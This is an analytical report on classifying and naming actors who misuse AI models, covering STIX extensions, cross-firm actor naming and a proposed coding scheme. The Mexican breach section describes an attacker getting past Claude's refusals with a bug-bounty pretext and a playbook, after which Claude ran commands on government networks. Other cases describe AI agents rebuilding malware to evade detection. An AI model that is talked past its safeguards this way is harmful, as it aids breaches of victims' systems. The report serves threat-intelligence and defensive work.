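For weapons and biology, the closest vocabularies describe the technology instead of the actor. Anthropic rated the Russian drone team's work by Technology Readiness Levels, a scale of how close a technology is to practical use. In one biology case, it referred to the Australia Group's list of export-controlled materials.

The table gives the closest match for each activity among the vocabularies already described. Specialists in fields such as fraud prevention may have more detailed ones.

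| Activity | Best available vocabulary | Closest STIX actor type | What remains undescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | DISARM for methods, the Breakout Scale for reach | "Nation-state" for state operators, "private-sector" for contractors if OASIS widens it | The client, the AI's role and any effect on the audience |
| Surveillance by state units | Meta's "gathering information", with the EU's "transnational information suppression" for some cases abroad | "Nation-state" | What the authorities do to the people they identify |
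| Commercial surveillance | Meta's "gathering information", with DISARM for fake accounts | "Private-sector" | The customer, and whether anyone has used the product |
| Fraud | DISARM's personas and Meta's chain | "Criminal" or "crime-syndicate", both awkward for a company | How the money changes hands, and the victims' losses |
| Illicit distillation | ATLAS | "Competitor" | Whether the rival extracted the outputs or bought them, and what it trained |
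| Weapons development | Technology Readiness Levels | Depends on the developer or client | The end user and the AI's contribution |
| Biological research | Export-control lists | None without evidence of harmful intent | The purpose of the work |

### One combined framework or several linked ones?

Nimmo and Hutchins make a good case for a single framework. Some operations combine several kinds of abuse, including one from Azerbaijan that used both hacking and disinformation, and investigators who look at only one kind may miss the rest. A common framework can also reveal shared habits. If spies, harassers and spammers all use the same type of AI-generated profile picture, one method of detecting it can help against all of them. AI developers could benefit in the same way, because many of the people they ban use VPNs and resellers, whatever their purpose.

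Choosing the right level of detail is difficult. "Gathering information" can mean reading a diplomat's profile or tracking a dissident's movements, but a framework that described every such activity precisely would be very large. It would still need separate measures of harm, because nobody can convert a Breakout category into money lost or exchanges copied.

Linked frameworks let each group of specialists maintain its own terms. A STIX record can already refer to both ATT&CK and DISARM techniques, so analysts don't need a new catalogue to describe an operation that steals emails and publishes them through fake news sites.

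The drawback is that records have to be translated between frameworks. When DISARM matched its techniques to the part of Meta's chain about disguising assets, it had no match yet for the items on malware sites and malicious apps. Some translations also work in only one direction. Meta's "posing as fictional journalist" becomes two DISARM techniques, but a record that contains only "Journalist Persona" cannot be translated back into the Meta entry, because the journalist might be real.

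Links are also of little use if each organisation creates its own. EDMO BELUX's *D5.2 Open source database of disinformation campaigns in machine readable format* (2026) identifies the lack of a shared language and data model as one cause of missed patterns and gaps in attribution.

Several linked frameworks still seem the better choice, if they share fields for the operator, the client and the confidence in each. S2T, for example, would have one actor record, linked to DISARM for its fake accounts and to a surveillance vocabulary for its profiling. Meta's ten steps could serve as a simple index for comparing cases.

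## Who could match names and maintain shared terms across companies?

Even if AI developers all used the same fields, someone would still have to decide when two companies' records are about the same people. Security firms have had this problem for years and have only partly solved it.

### Why one actor has several names

Security firms see different parts of the same activity. Secureworks calls what a firm can see its "aperture", which depends on its customers, its sources and the data it collects. Secureworks monitored the networks of over 4,000 customers and investigated more than 1,000 incidents in 2019. A firm with different customers would see different victims of the same hackers, and might not realise the break-ins were connected.

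Firms can also group similar evidence differently. Proofpoint tracks TA505 as one criminal group, while Secureworks treats the name as covering several groups with their own tools and operations. Secureworks accepts that the groups may all belong together, but finds it more useful to separate them. A list of synonyms can't resolve this difference, because TA505 has no single equivalent among Secureworks' groups.

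The boundaries can also change. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns* describes how researchers noticed overlaps in 2020 between three operations, Dream Job, North Star and Interception. By 2022 they were using "Operation Dream Job" as an umbrella term for the other two.

A firm that adopts a competitor's name also appears to accept the competitor's view of which activity belongs under it, usually without seeing all the evidence. Inventing a new name is safer for the firm but less convenient for everyone else.

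### Provisional and permanent names

Most large firms have one kind of label for activity they are still investigating and another for groups they understand better.

| Firm | Provisional label | Permanent name |
|---|---|---|
| Google | UNC and a number | APT or FIN and a number |
| Microsoft | "Storm" and a number | A weather name, such as Midnight Blizzard |
| CrowdStrike | Sometimes a name for the activity, such as StellarParticle | An animal that indicates a country or motive, such as Fancy Bear |
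| Unit 42 | CL, a motive and a number, such as CL-CRI-1131 | A constellation, such as Cloaked Ursa |
| Trend Micro | "SHADOW", a word and a number | Two words, such as Void Rabisu |
| Dragos | TAT ("Temporary Activity Thread") and a number | A mineral, such as Voltzite |

Provisional labels let a firm publish before it is sure of a match. Trend Micro's *SHADOW-VOID-042* describes a campaign with several similarities to Void Rabisu, a group aligned with Russian interests. Trend Micro is tracking the campaign separately until it finds a more definite link.

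One operation can quickly acquire many names. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' widely used network software. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the industry at first called them UNC2452, NOBELIUM, StellarParticle, Dark Halo and SolarStorm. In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, in statements that referred to APT29, Cozy Bear and The Dukes. MITRE now lists it as an APT29 campaign. The governments probably had evidence that no single firm had, and AI developers can't count on similar help for most of the people they ban.

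### The Microsoft and CrowdStrike mapping

In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they were matching their names for the same actors. Their analysts had already compared their names for more than 80 actors. They confirmed, for example, that Microsoft's Volt Typhoon is CrowdStrike's Vanguard Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and that Secret Blizzard is Venomous Bear, a Russian one. Google's Mandiant and Unit 42 were also to contribute.

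The companies kept their own names and said they were not trying to create a single standard. This made agreement easier, since nobody had to give up a well-known brand or rewrite old reports. Readers still have to look up each name, but they can trust a match that both companies' analysts have checked more than one an outsider put together from public reports.

CrowdStrike was tracking 281 named adversaries by early 2026, according to VentureBeat, so 80 matches would cover fewer than a third of them. The actors that two large firms can match most easily are likely to be long-established, whereas many of the people AI developers ban have no earlier record. A simple table of equivalent names also can't record partial overlaps between groups, or the disagreements about specific activity that MITRE ATT&CK's *Groups* mentions.

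The project could still be a useful starting point for AI developers, because Microsoft and Google both track hackers and sell access to AI models. The two companies could add a developer's labels to an existing list without a new organisation.

### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

Anthropic links GTG-20006, its label for a Russian espionage actor, to Midnight Blizzard only by saying that its attribution is consistent with public reporting. This is a weaker claim than saying the two labels refer to the same group. Anthropic may have seen only one team or a few operators from a larger group, in which case GTG-20006 would be part of Midnight Blizzard. One operator used the handle "JackPoterz", but Anthropic does not say how many others there were.

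The second connection is to CaptiveCrunch, Microsoft's name for the actor's hotel Wi-Fi method. The actor broke into at least three companies that run such networks and redirected guests to its own servers, where it tried to trick them into installing malware. "CaptiveCrunch" should not be listed as an alias for the actor, since another group could copy the method. Anthropic's account also doesn't mention whom Microsoft held responsible.

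Other firms can test the match because Anthropic published indicators and the names of the actor's malware, including PowerChrome for Windows and GiftDrop for Android. It also identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The case for a match would be much stronger if a security firm found PowerChrome on a victim's machine while investigating Midnight Blizzard.

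Until then, a shared list should record GTG-20006 as probably related to Midnight Blizzard, with Anthropic as the source. Listing it as another name for APT29 would add Anthropic's findings to a profile that thousands of defenders use, without showing that the link is uncertain.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The Mexican case is harder because at least six organisations have described it or something similar. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, made the breach public on 25 February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude among publicly accessible material online. It did not name a group and doubted that a foreign government was involved.

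The attacker told Claude the work was part of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report security flaws. Claude objected to instructions to delete logs, but the attacker got past its refusals by giving it a detailed playbook. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker also asked ChatGPT how to move through the networks, which credentials were needed and how likely the attack was to be detected.

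OpenAI said its tools had refused the attempts that broke its rules. Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial systems, describes a larger role for OpenAI's models in *AI in the Breach*. It examined over 350 files from the intrusion into a water utility in Monterrey and found that GPT models had processed the collected data and written structured reports in Spanish. Both accounts could be true if the models refused requests that looked like hacking but accepted those that looked like data analysis.

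Neither developer could see the whole operation in its own logs. Anthropic's logs held most of the technical work, while much of the activity in OpenAI's may have looked like someone summarising documents. Gambit could connect the two because it had the attacker's files. Both companies banned the accounts involved, but neither company's statement gave the attacker a name that the other could use.

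### Which labels cover the same activity?

| Label | Used by | What it covers | Match with the breach Gambit described |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADOW-AETHER-040 | Trend Micro | The breach, plus attacks on other governments and businesses in Latin America | Confirmed through indicators |
| TAT26-12 | Dragos | The activity Dragos examined at the water utility | Same case, from Gambit's material |
| A campaign entry | MITRE | The AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure | Almost certainly the same |
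| CL-CRI-1131 | Unit 42 | Attacks on a transport organisation, ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador | Possible, but not established |
| Operation Escaneo | CloudSEK | Attacks mainly on Mexican organisations, with others in Ecuador and Portugal | Possible, but not established |

Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* confirms its match using indicators from a detailed earlier report, which was evidently Gambit's. Trend Micro had also found a server where the attackers had exposed their conversations with an AI agent. The two firms may have been looking at largely the same leaked material, so their agreement shows that the labels match but doesn't necessarily confirm the facts independently. SHADOW-AETHER-040 is the broader label, because Trend Micro includes targets in finance, aviation and retail.

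Dragos worked from files that Gambit supplied and found no overlap with any group it already tracked. SecurityWeek reports the label TAT26-12.

The second pair of labels in the table also match. Unit 42 identifies CL-CRI-1131 with Operation Escaneo, and the Unit 42 and CloudSEK reports include the same server address. CloudSEK's *Operation Escaneo* attributes the activity, with medium confidence, to a hacking group called Mexican Mafia or Pancho Villa.

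The connection between the two sets of labels is much weaker. Both groups of attackers targeted Mexican government bodies and water utilities and used Chisel and Neo-reGeorg, but these are public tools that many other hackers use. CloudSEK says that Gambit's breach "was not attributed to Mexican Mafia", then says with high confidence that the actor it studied is "following the same footsteps", which could mean the same people or imitators. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's findings as earlier reporting but doesn't say that the same attackers were responsible.

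The dates are also inconclusive. The earliest web certificate that Unit 42 lists for CL-CRI-1131 is from 27 February 2026, two days after Gambit's public disclosure. Attackers who had just been exposed might well set up new infrastructure, but CloudSEK dates some of the activity it found to 2025, before the disclosure.

Putting all these labels in one row of a list would cause a serious error. CloudSEK's medium-confidence attribution would be applied to the breach that Gambit described, and readers would see Mexican Mafia blamed for the theft of the taxpayer records. Each match might look reasonable, but no investigator has drawn that conclusion with any stated confidence.

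Trend Micro and Unit 42 also describe a separate campaign against Brazilian financial organisations, which Trend Micro calls SHADOW-AETHER-064 and Unit 42 calls CL-CRI-1163. The labels probably match, because both firms found version 9 of a tunnelling tool called SockTz. The tool is custom, so it is better evidence of a match than Chisel. Unit 42 also cites earlier research that tied SockTz to attacks on JBoss web servers, and Trend Micro saw attacks of this kind in its Brazilian case.

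Trend Micro at first thought the Brazilian and Mexican campaigns might be related. It separated them mainly because the Brazilian attackers' files contained Portuguese, while the others worked in Spanish. Unit 42 also treats them as separate, although it found overlapping relay infrastructure. Language is reasonable evidence here because attackers have little reason to disguise notes in their own scripts, but a team can include speakers of both languages.

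### A campaign or a group in ATT&CK?

Version 20 of ATT&CK includes the breach as a campaign, and MITRE mentions no group behind it in its summary of the release. MITRE's wording is almost identical to the title of Gambit's detailed report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico’s Government Infrastructure*, so that report was probably the main source.

A campaign entry suits the evidence because it does not require a named group. MITRE simply calls the people responsible "threat actors" in such entries.

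GTG-1002 is a precedent for how an AI developer's label can enter the catalogue. MITRE included the label in its description of the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, as the name of the actor responsible, but named the campaign after the company that discovered it. If MITRE names later entries the same way, many campaigns may end up named after AI companies.

### Possible maintainers

| Candidate | What it already has | Main weakness |
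|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Lasting numbers for groups and campaigns, and a process for updating them | Relies on public reports and is close to the US government |
| OASIS | Control of the STIX format and its vocabularies | Does not track real actors |
| Frontier Model Forum | An agreement between leading AI developers to share information | Small membership and little public output on individual actors |
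| MISP community | An open list of threat actors with synonyms and graded links | Quality depends on contributors |
| A US AI information-sharing centre | Official backing, as proposed in 2025 | A remit centred on security and critical infrastructure |

MITRE is the most obvious candidate to maintain public records. Anthropic was already discussing changes to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue with it in June 2026. MITRE has also created the ATT&CK Advisory Council, which gives outsiders a formal way to influence the catalogue. Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates* describes the council as drawing on government, academia and the private sector. AI developers could seek seats on it.

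MITRE also has experience working with companies. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025) names Microsoft, Verizon Business and several banks as partners in its tools for keeping up with new versions. The center's *Blog Posts* also mention F3, a fraud framework, which could describe some scams ATT&CK leaves out. But MITRE has nothing comparable for surveillance or influence operations.

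Relying on government money is a risk. In April 2025, MITRE's federal contract to run its CVE list, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, was within a day of ending when the government extended it. Companies that had built their records around ATT&CK would have problems if its funding came under a similar threat.

OASIS is better suited to maintaining the fields and definitions than the names. It could add a type for influence contractors or an object for prompts, and each company would then fill in its own records. It hosts a project to extend STIX to influence operations. It also hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, whose members have included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these developers would not have to join an unfamiliar organisation. But OASIS works slowly, and was still correcting the 2021 version of STIX four years later.

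Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. This makes it the best place for matches that the companies can't publish, such as an email address that appears on two platforms. But some of its founders compete closely with each other, and it has no obvious authority over developers outside it. A list that only members could see would also be of little use to security firms like Gambit.

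MISP is free software for sharing threat intelligence, and its main developers work at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Its community publishes a list of threat actors in which each entry has a permanent identifier and a set of synonyms. Contributors can mark two entries as similar and state how likely the match is. GTG-20006 could therefore have its own entry, with a "likely" link to Midnight Blizzard. This list is the closest of the existing ones to what the two AI cases require. Anyone can propose a change, so the list can grow quickly, but a contributor may copy a doubtful match from a news story.

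The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. That would include the attempt to reach the Monterrey utility's control systems if it had happened in the United States, but probably not a fake dating app or a paid propaganda campaign. Foreign developers may also hesitate to send reports to an American security department.

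No candidate suits the whole job. The most practical arrangement would be for OASIS to maintain the fields, MITRE to record well-documented campaigns, and MISP to hold the wider list of names and links. The Frontier Model Forum could handle private comparisons between developers and pass on any match that its members agreed to publish.

### Obstacles to sharing

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle. A banned user's conversations may contain personal details about victims, colleagues or unrelated people. Some users also reach models through resellers' relays or stolen API keys, so a developer that shared account details could expose a reseller's innocent customers or the keys' owners.

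Companies that share threat information have only partial legal protection. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share indicators of cyber threats, but requires them to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Its definitions concern the security of information systems, so a record about a romance scam or an influence contractor may not qualify. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it temporarily, which probably made companies less willing to rely on it. A company that publicly names a business, as Anthropic named LKM Company and S2T, also risks a defamation claim if the accusation is wrong.

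Antitrust concerns are most serious for distillation. If several American developers share a list of competitors to exclude from their services, the arrangement could look like a boycott even if the evidence of fraud is strong.

Rivalry also affects what companies publish. Gambit released its findings about Mexico on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had good reason to want its account to be prominent. AI developers have an incentive to report less, because a detailed case often shows that their model helped. In the Mexican case, Anthropic acknowledged that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards, while OpenAI emphasised its tools' refusals. A shared record that had to include what each model did would make such differences easier to see, which some companies may not want.

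Naming a state can also have political consequences. China has repeatedly rejected American findings about Volt Typhoon, and a Chinese government cybersecurity centre accused the United States of inventing the group. An organisation that accepted a label for a Chinese operation could lose access to Chinese partners or customers. Victims may object as well. After Gambit's report, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state government of Jalisco denied that attackers had entered its systems.

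A neutral name reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Organisations can use SHADOW-AETHER-040 without accusing anyone, while using "Midnight Blizzard" implies a judgement about Russia. A maintainer could use plain numbers, as MITRE does for groups, and record each attribution separately with the name of whoever made it. MITRE or MISP could then record that Anthropic blames a state without endorsing the claim.

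### Sharing terms without user data

Many of these objections apply to sharing evidence about individuals, which a shared vocabulary doesn't require. Two companies can agree on what "state-directed" means, or on how to record an AI agent's role, without exchanging prompts. They can also publish a cluster's start and end dates, type and links to other clusters, with their confidence in each, much as they do now in running text.

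Companies can often match names by sharing only a little information, though they sometimes need more. Trend Micro used published indicators to connect the campaign it was tracking to the Mexican breach, and Unit 42 and CloudSEK had both identified the same server address. Neither match required anyone to hand over customer records. Unit 42 also shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of competing security firms, so rivals can still exchange information routinely.

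This approach works less well for misuse that involves no intrusion. A propagandist who only asks a model to write articles may leave no malware or attack server, and the best evidence of a match may be an email address, a phone number or a distinctive prompt. Developers could compare hashes (scrambled versions) of email addresses, so that a company learns only which ones it already has. But anyone who can guess an address can check whether its hash is on the list, so the list still needs protection. Developers would need a restricted channel for this data, with rules on who can see it and how long they can keep it. The resulting label and its confidence level could be public.

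## What would an adapted vocabulary look like when applied to real cases?

An adapted vocabulary could add a few fields to STIX, each with a short list of defined values. AI developers could instead use STIX unchanged or write a new standard.

### Three options

Using STIX as it stands requires the least work. Its fields for describing threat actors accept any value, so a company could label the French advertising agency behind GTG-54002 an "influence-contractor" without approval. But if a second company wrote "influence-for-hire", software would treat the two as different types. STIX also has no field for what the AI model did, so that information would go in running text, as it does in MITRE's entry for the GTG-1002 campaign.

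The second option is for companies to agree on extra values and fields and add them through STIX's extension mechanism. Software that already reads STIX could still use the rest of each record.

A new standard could be built around accounts and conversations instead of computer networks, which would suit companies that mainly want to exchange prompts. But many cases also involve ordinary traces of hacking. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor, used Windows, Android and iOS malware, phishing sites and hijacked mailboxes. STIX can already describe all of these. Designers of a new standard would have to recreate those parts of STIX or translate between the two formats, and security firms would need new software to read the new one. Extending STIX therefore seems the best choice.

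### How STIX extensions work

To extend STIX, an organisation first writes an *extension definition*, a STIX object that gives the extension's name, version and creator and links to a schema. The schema is a file that specifies the new fields and their allowed values. Each record that uses the extension includes the definition's identifier, followed by the new fields. The recipient's software can use the schema to check the record.

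A shortened record for GTG-54002 could look like this, without the usual dates and identifiers:

```json
{
  "type": "intrusion-set",
  "name": "GTG-54002",
  "primary_motivation": "personal-gain",
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--example": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
      "actor_type": "company",
      "state_relation": "none-found",
      "model_role": "production"
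    }
  }
}
```

The type, name and motivation are ordinary STIX fields. The last three fields are new and record that a company ran the operation, that investigators found no government behind it, and that the model produced material for people to use.

OASIS also allows extensions that create new types of object, such as one for prompts. It prefers new fields to be nested inside the extension, as they are here, because two organisations might otherwise use the same field name for different things. An extension must not redefine anything already in STIX. Software that does not recognise an extension may ignore it and read the rest of the record, or may reject the whole record.

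New values for an open vocabulary are simpler to add, because STIX accepts them even without an extension. OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025), a draft guide, gives the example of Zig, a programming language missing from the suggested list of languages for malware. Checking software may therefore flag it as a possible typo. An extension can add "zig" to the list so that other users know it is intentional, but OASIS's own checking software does not yet use such additions to suppress the warning.

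OASIS keeps a public repository of STIX extensions on GitHub. The STIX committee decides which extensions to include, controls the repository's copies, and can make an extension a candidate for a future version of STIX. Organisations can also publish their extensions elsewhere or keep them private, for example to experiment or to share them within a closed group. AI developers could start with a private extension and publish it once their analysts apply it consistently.

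Some of the work might fit within OASIS's *Threat Actor Context (TAC) Technical Committee*, whose charter lists threat actor subtypes and motive vocabularies as possible additions to STIX.

### What existing proposals offer

The security company Sophos has a classification for attacks that involve AI. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* separates malicious use of AI from attacks on AI systems, then divides malicious use into three classes by how much the AI does:

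- In *AI-generated* attacks, a model produces something such as a phishing message or a script, and a person takes over.
- In *AI-augmented* attacks, a model adds to an existing capability while the attack is running. For example, the malware LameHug asked a hosted language model to write commands for each Ukrainian government machine it infected.
- In *AI-orchestrated* attacks, an agent carries out the steps towards a goal that a person has set.

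Sophos intends these classes as a quick first label, before analysts turn to a more detailed framework such as ATLAS. The classes describe attacks, so a spy and a thief who use AI in the same way get the same label. They are therefore a good basis for one field in a larger scheme, but not for the whole scheme.

The boundary between the first two classes is unclear. Sophos lists writing exploits with a coding assistant under "AI-generated" and automated exploit development under "AI-augmented". GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, had Claude develop and debug a WordPress exploit, which could fit either class.

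*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an older proposal from Google DeepMind, built a taxonomy from about 200 media reports of misuse between January 2023 and March 2024. It distinguished misuse of a model's abilities from attacks on the model, and it listed tactics separately from goals. Separating tactics from goals is still useful, but the tactics listed are dated because the reports predate agents that could run large parts of an intrusion. Media reports also tend to cover harm that the public can see, such as faked images of real people, while developers see much of the preparation.

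Krawczyk and colleagues' paper on attacks against AI systems has no list of people who misuse models, but its review of existing databases offers two lessons. Contributors to the AI Incident Database, which had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, nearly always fill in basic fields such as the date and the harmed party. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in the optional fields for classifying an incident inconsistently and often leave them empty. A scheme for AI developers should therefore have few fields and require an answer in each. The second lesson comes from GMF, a taxonomy of AI failures that lets annotators give a confidence level and cite the text that supports a classification. Analysts who disagree can then check whether they relied on different evidence.

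### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is an illustration made for this report, and no company or standards body uses it. Each of its eight fields covers a single question.

| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor type | *Individual*; *informal group*; *company*; *state body*, such as a ministry, police unit or intelligence service; *political organisation*, such as a party or movement; *unknown* |
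| Relation to a state | *Part of the state*; *directed*, if there is evidence of orders or a contract; *aligned*, if the work serves a government's interests but investigators cannot establish a link; *none found*, if investigators report finding no evidence of a link; *unknown* |
| Motive | *Money*; *political cause*; *intelligence*, meaning information for a government; *competitive advantage*; *research*; *unknown* |
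| Activity | *Intrusion*, *influence*, *surveillance*, *fraud*, *weapons*, *biology*, *distillation* or *access resale* |
| Role of the model | *Advice*, if it answers questions; *production*, if it makes text, code or other material for people to use; *execution*, if it carries out steps that a person chooses; *orchestration*, if it chooses and links steps with little direction; *asset*, if the actor takes or sells its outputs or access to it; *unknown* |
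| Means of access | *Ordinary account*; *disguised account*, with a false identity or hidden location; *stolen credentials*; *reseller*; *unknown* |
| Stage observed | *Requested*; *supplied* by the model; *used*, according to the developer's own records; *confirmed* by evidence from elsewhere |
| Confidence | *Low*, *medium*, *high* or *not stated*, given separately for the actor type and the relation to a state |

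An operation can have several activities and means of access, but only one value in each of the other fields, except confidence, which has two. If the model had several roles, the analyst records the one with the most autonomy, unless the actor mainly wanted the model's outputs or access to it. The stage is the furthest point that any important part of the operation reached.

The fields describe whoever ran the operation, and a client gets a separate record. Analysts must fill in every field and attach the sentence or log entry that supports each value. They should copy the investigators' confidence level rather than infer one from words such as "likely".

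Most of the fields would go in an extension to the intrusion set object, so a developer could record a probable actor type without creating a threat actor object for people it has not identified. Motive would stay in the STIX motivation field, because OASIS advises against adding a field that duplicates an existing one. "Money", "political cause" and "competitive advantage" roughly match STIX's "personal-gain", "ideology" and "organizational-gain". The other motives would be added to that field as new values.

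### Five coded cases

These codes are based on Anthropic's published descriptions. In the biology case, they describe the operator of the relay service that passed many customers' requests through one account.

| Field | GTG-20006 | GTG-50029 | GTG-54002 | GTG-16005 | Biology relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what | Russian espionage actor | French-speaking hacktivist | French advertising agency | Alibaba's distillation campaign | Operator of the relay |
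| Actor type | State body | Individual | Company | Company | Unknown |
| Relation to a state | Part of the state | Unknown | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| Motive | Intelligence | Political cause | Money | Competitive advantage | Money |
| Activity | Intrusion | Intrusion, surveillance | Influence | Distillation | Access resale |
| Role of the model | Orchestration | Orchestration | Production | Asset | Asset |
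| Means of access | Unknown | Stolen credentials | Ordinary account | Disguised account, reseller | Disguised account |
| Stage observed | Used | Used | Confirmed | Used | Used |
| Confidence in type | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | High | Not stated |
| Confidence in relation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic gives an overall confidence level for the attribution in only one of the five cases, GTG-16005. Its investigators may well have recorded levels for the others, so the company could probably fill many of these gaps from its own files. "Unknown" in the table means only that the published account doesn't include the information.

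The next table compares these codes with a plain STIX record.

| Case | What plain STIX records | What the new fields add | Where coders could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | "Nation-state" and "spy", with the malware, targets and a link to Midnight Blizzard | AI agents linked steps of the operation | Execution or orchestration |
| GTG-50029 | "Activist", acting alone, with the techniques and targets | The actor reached the model through other people's keys | Whether a search engine for leaked personal data is surveillance |
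| GTG-54002 | At best "private-sector", if that type covers influence | A company produced the material, with no state link found | None found or aligned |
| GTG-16005 | "Competitor", with "organizational-gain" as the motive | The model's outputs were the target, and the accounts were fraudulent | Asset or production |
| Biology relay | "Unknown", perhaps with the role of infrastructure operator | The operator resold access under a disguised identity | Whether the operator is a threat actor at all |

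GTG-20006 is difficult to code because parts of its operation had different degrees of autonomy. Anthropic describes a person making each targeting decision while Claude ran commands on victims' networks, which would be coded as "execution". But the actor also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud files with no human involvement. Other agents checked whether security products detected the malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Under the rule that the highest degree of autonomy determines the code, the case is "orchestration", but that code hides how much a person still controlled. A full record could code each part separately.

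The actor type for GTG-20006 is also uncertain. Anthropic calls the actor a "state espionage operator" in one passage and "state-nexus" in another. A coder relying on the second phrase might choose "aligned" or "unknown", because "nexus" could mean anything from employment to a loose connection.

The hacktivist's case shows why the scheme allows several activities. GTG-50029 gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, then combined the stolen data with earlier leaks in a search engine called "fafsearch". Visitors to its dark-web pages could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. The label "intrusion" alone would leave out this second harm, which affected many people whose computers the actor never touched. An analyst might object that "surveillance" means continuing observation, so the definition would need to specify whether a one-off compilation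 of personal data counts.

The disagreement over GTG-54002 is about the client. The agency's network published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo that typically supported the position of the country's government. Anthropic found no government direction, so the agency's label is "none found", although the articles alone might justify "aligned". The client would have a separate record, labeled "unknown".

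Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its own training infrastructure, which fits "production", but "asset" seems better for the whole operation because its main purpose was to collect Claude's reasoning. Coders could also disagree about the stage. Anthropic was the victim, so its logs might count as the victim's confirmation that the operators took the outputs. But Anthropic cannot tell from those logs what happened to the outputs inside Alibaba, so "used" is the safer value.

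The role field should not be used to measure severity. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of its most serious cases. The codes also do not replace ATT&CK, DISARM or the Breakout Scale.

### Would two analysts choose the same values?

The scheme is useful for tracking trends only if different analysts usually code a case the same way. To test this, two analysts would independently code the same cases, using the same evidence and written definitions. The cases should be a random sample of a developer's bans, because published cases are often already classified. Ideally the analysts would work for different companies, since colleagues may share coding habits that aren't in the definitions.

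The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree. But two analysts will agree on some cases by chance, especially if one value is very common. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each analyst uses each value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

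In this invented example, two analysts decide whether the model's role in 100 cases was orchestration.

| | Analyst B: orchestration | Analyst B: another role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: orchestration | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Analyst A: another role | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The analysts agree on 15 + 65 = 80 cases, so pₒ is 0.80. Analyst A chooses "orchestration" 30% of the time and analyst B 20%, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of cases. They would both choose another role in 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%. The sum, pₑ, is 0.62, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47.

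The analysts agreed on 80% of the cases, but achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". In the table, analyst A chose "orchestration" in 15 cases where analyst B did not, so the two probably differ on how much human direction the definition allows.

Kappa can be misleading for rare values. Suppose two analysts each code 3 of 100 cases as biology, but only one case is coded that way by both. They agree on 96 cases overall, yet kappa is only about 0.31. A report on the test should therefore include both kappa and the full table for each field. For ordered fields such as the stage observed, weighted kappa can count "used" versus "confirmed" as a smaller disagreement than "requested" versus "confirmed".

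High agreement between two analysts would not prove that their codes are correct, because both might believe the same false statement in a prompt. The sample should therefore include some older cases in which later evidence settled the facts, with that evidence withheld from the analysts. If language models do the coding, agreement between two runs of one model would not prove correctness either, because both runs may repeat the same mistake.

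Evidence on how consistently analysts apply ATT&CK seems limited. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined 37 threats for which at least two security products had detection rules, and found that the products often labelled the same threat with different techniques. This is only indirect evidence, because writing detection rules is a different task from analysing a case file.

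Anthropic could run a better test with the account summaries from its ATT&CK study. Two analysts could each map the same random sample to ATT&CK and code it with the new fields. If they agreed on techniques but not on actor types, for example, Anthropic could publish the techniques with more confidence than the actor types.

### Do types make weak attributions look stronger?

A value chosen from a list can look more certain than the analyst's written assessment. An analyst may write that an actor is "suspected" of working for a state, but a colleague may see only "state body" in a search result. A separate confidence level helps only if it appears wherever the value does.

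The scheme puts the actor type and its confidence level in the same STIX extension, so software that ignores the extension loses both. If the type were in a standard STIX field instead, that software would keep the type without the confidence level. For the same reason, developers should avoid copying the type into the record's name or description.

Even with these measures, a journalist or government official could quote a type without its confidence level. Developers could reduce that risk by leaving low-confidence types out of public summaries. Using free text instead of types doesn't solve the problem, because developers word their attributions loosely.

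### How quickly would the lists age?

Some of the lists would go out of date quickly. After its November 2025 report, Anthropic identified a new category of misuse, the use of Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, and by September 2026 it had six cases to publish. A list of activities from 2025 might well have had no category for them.

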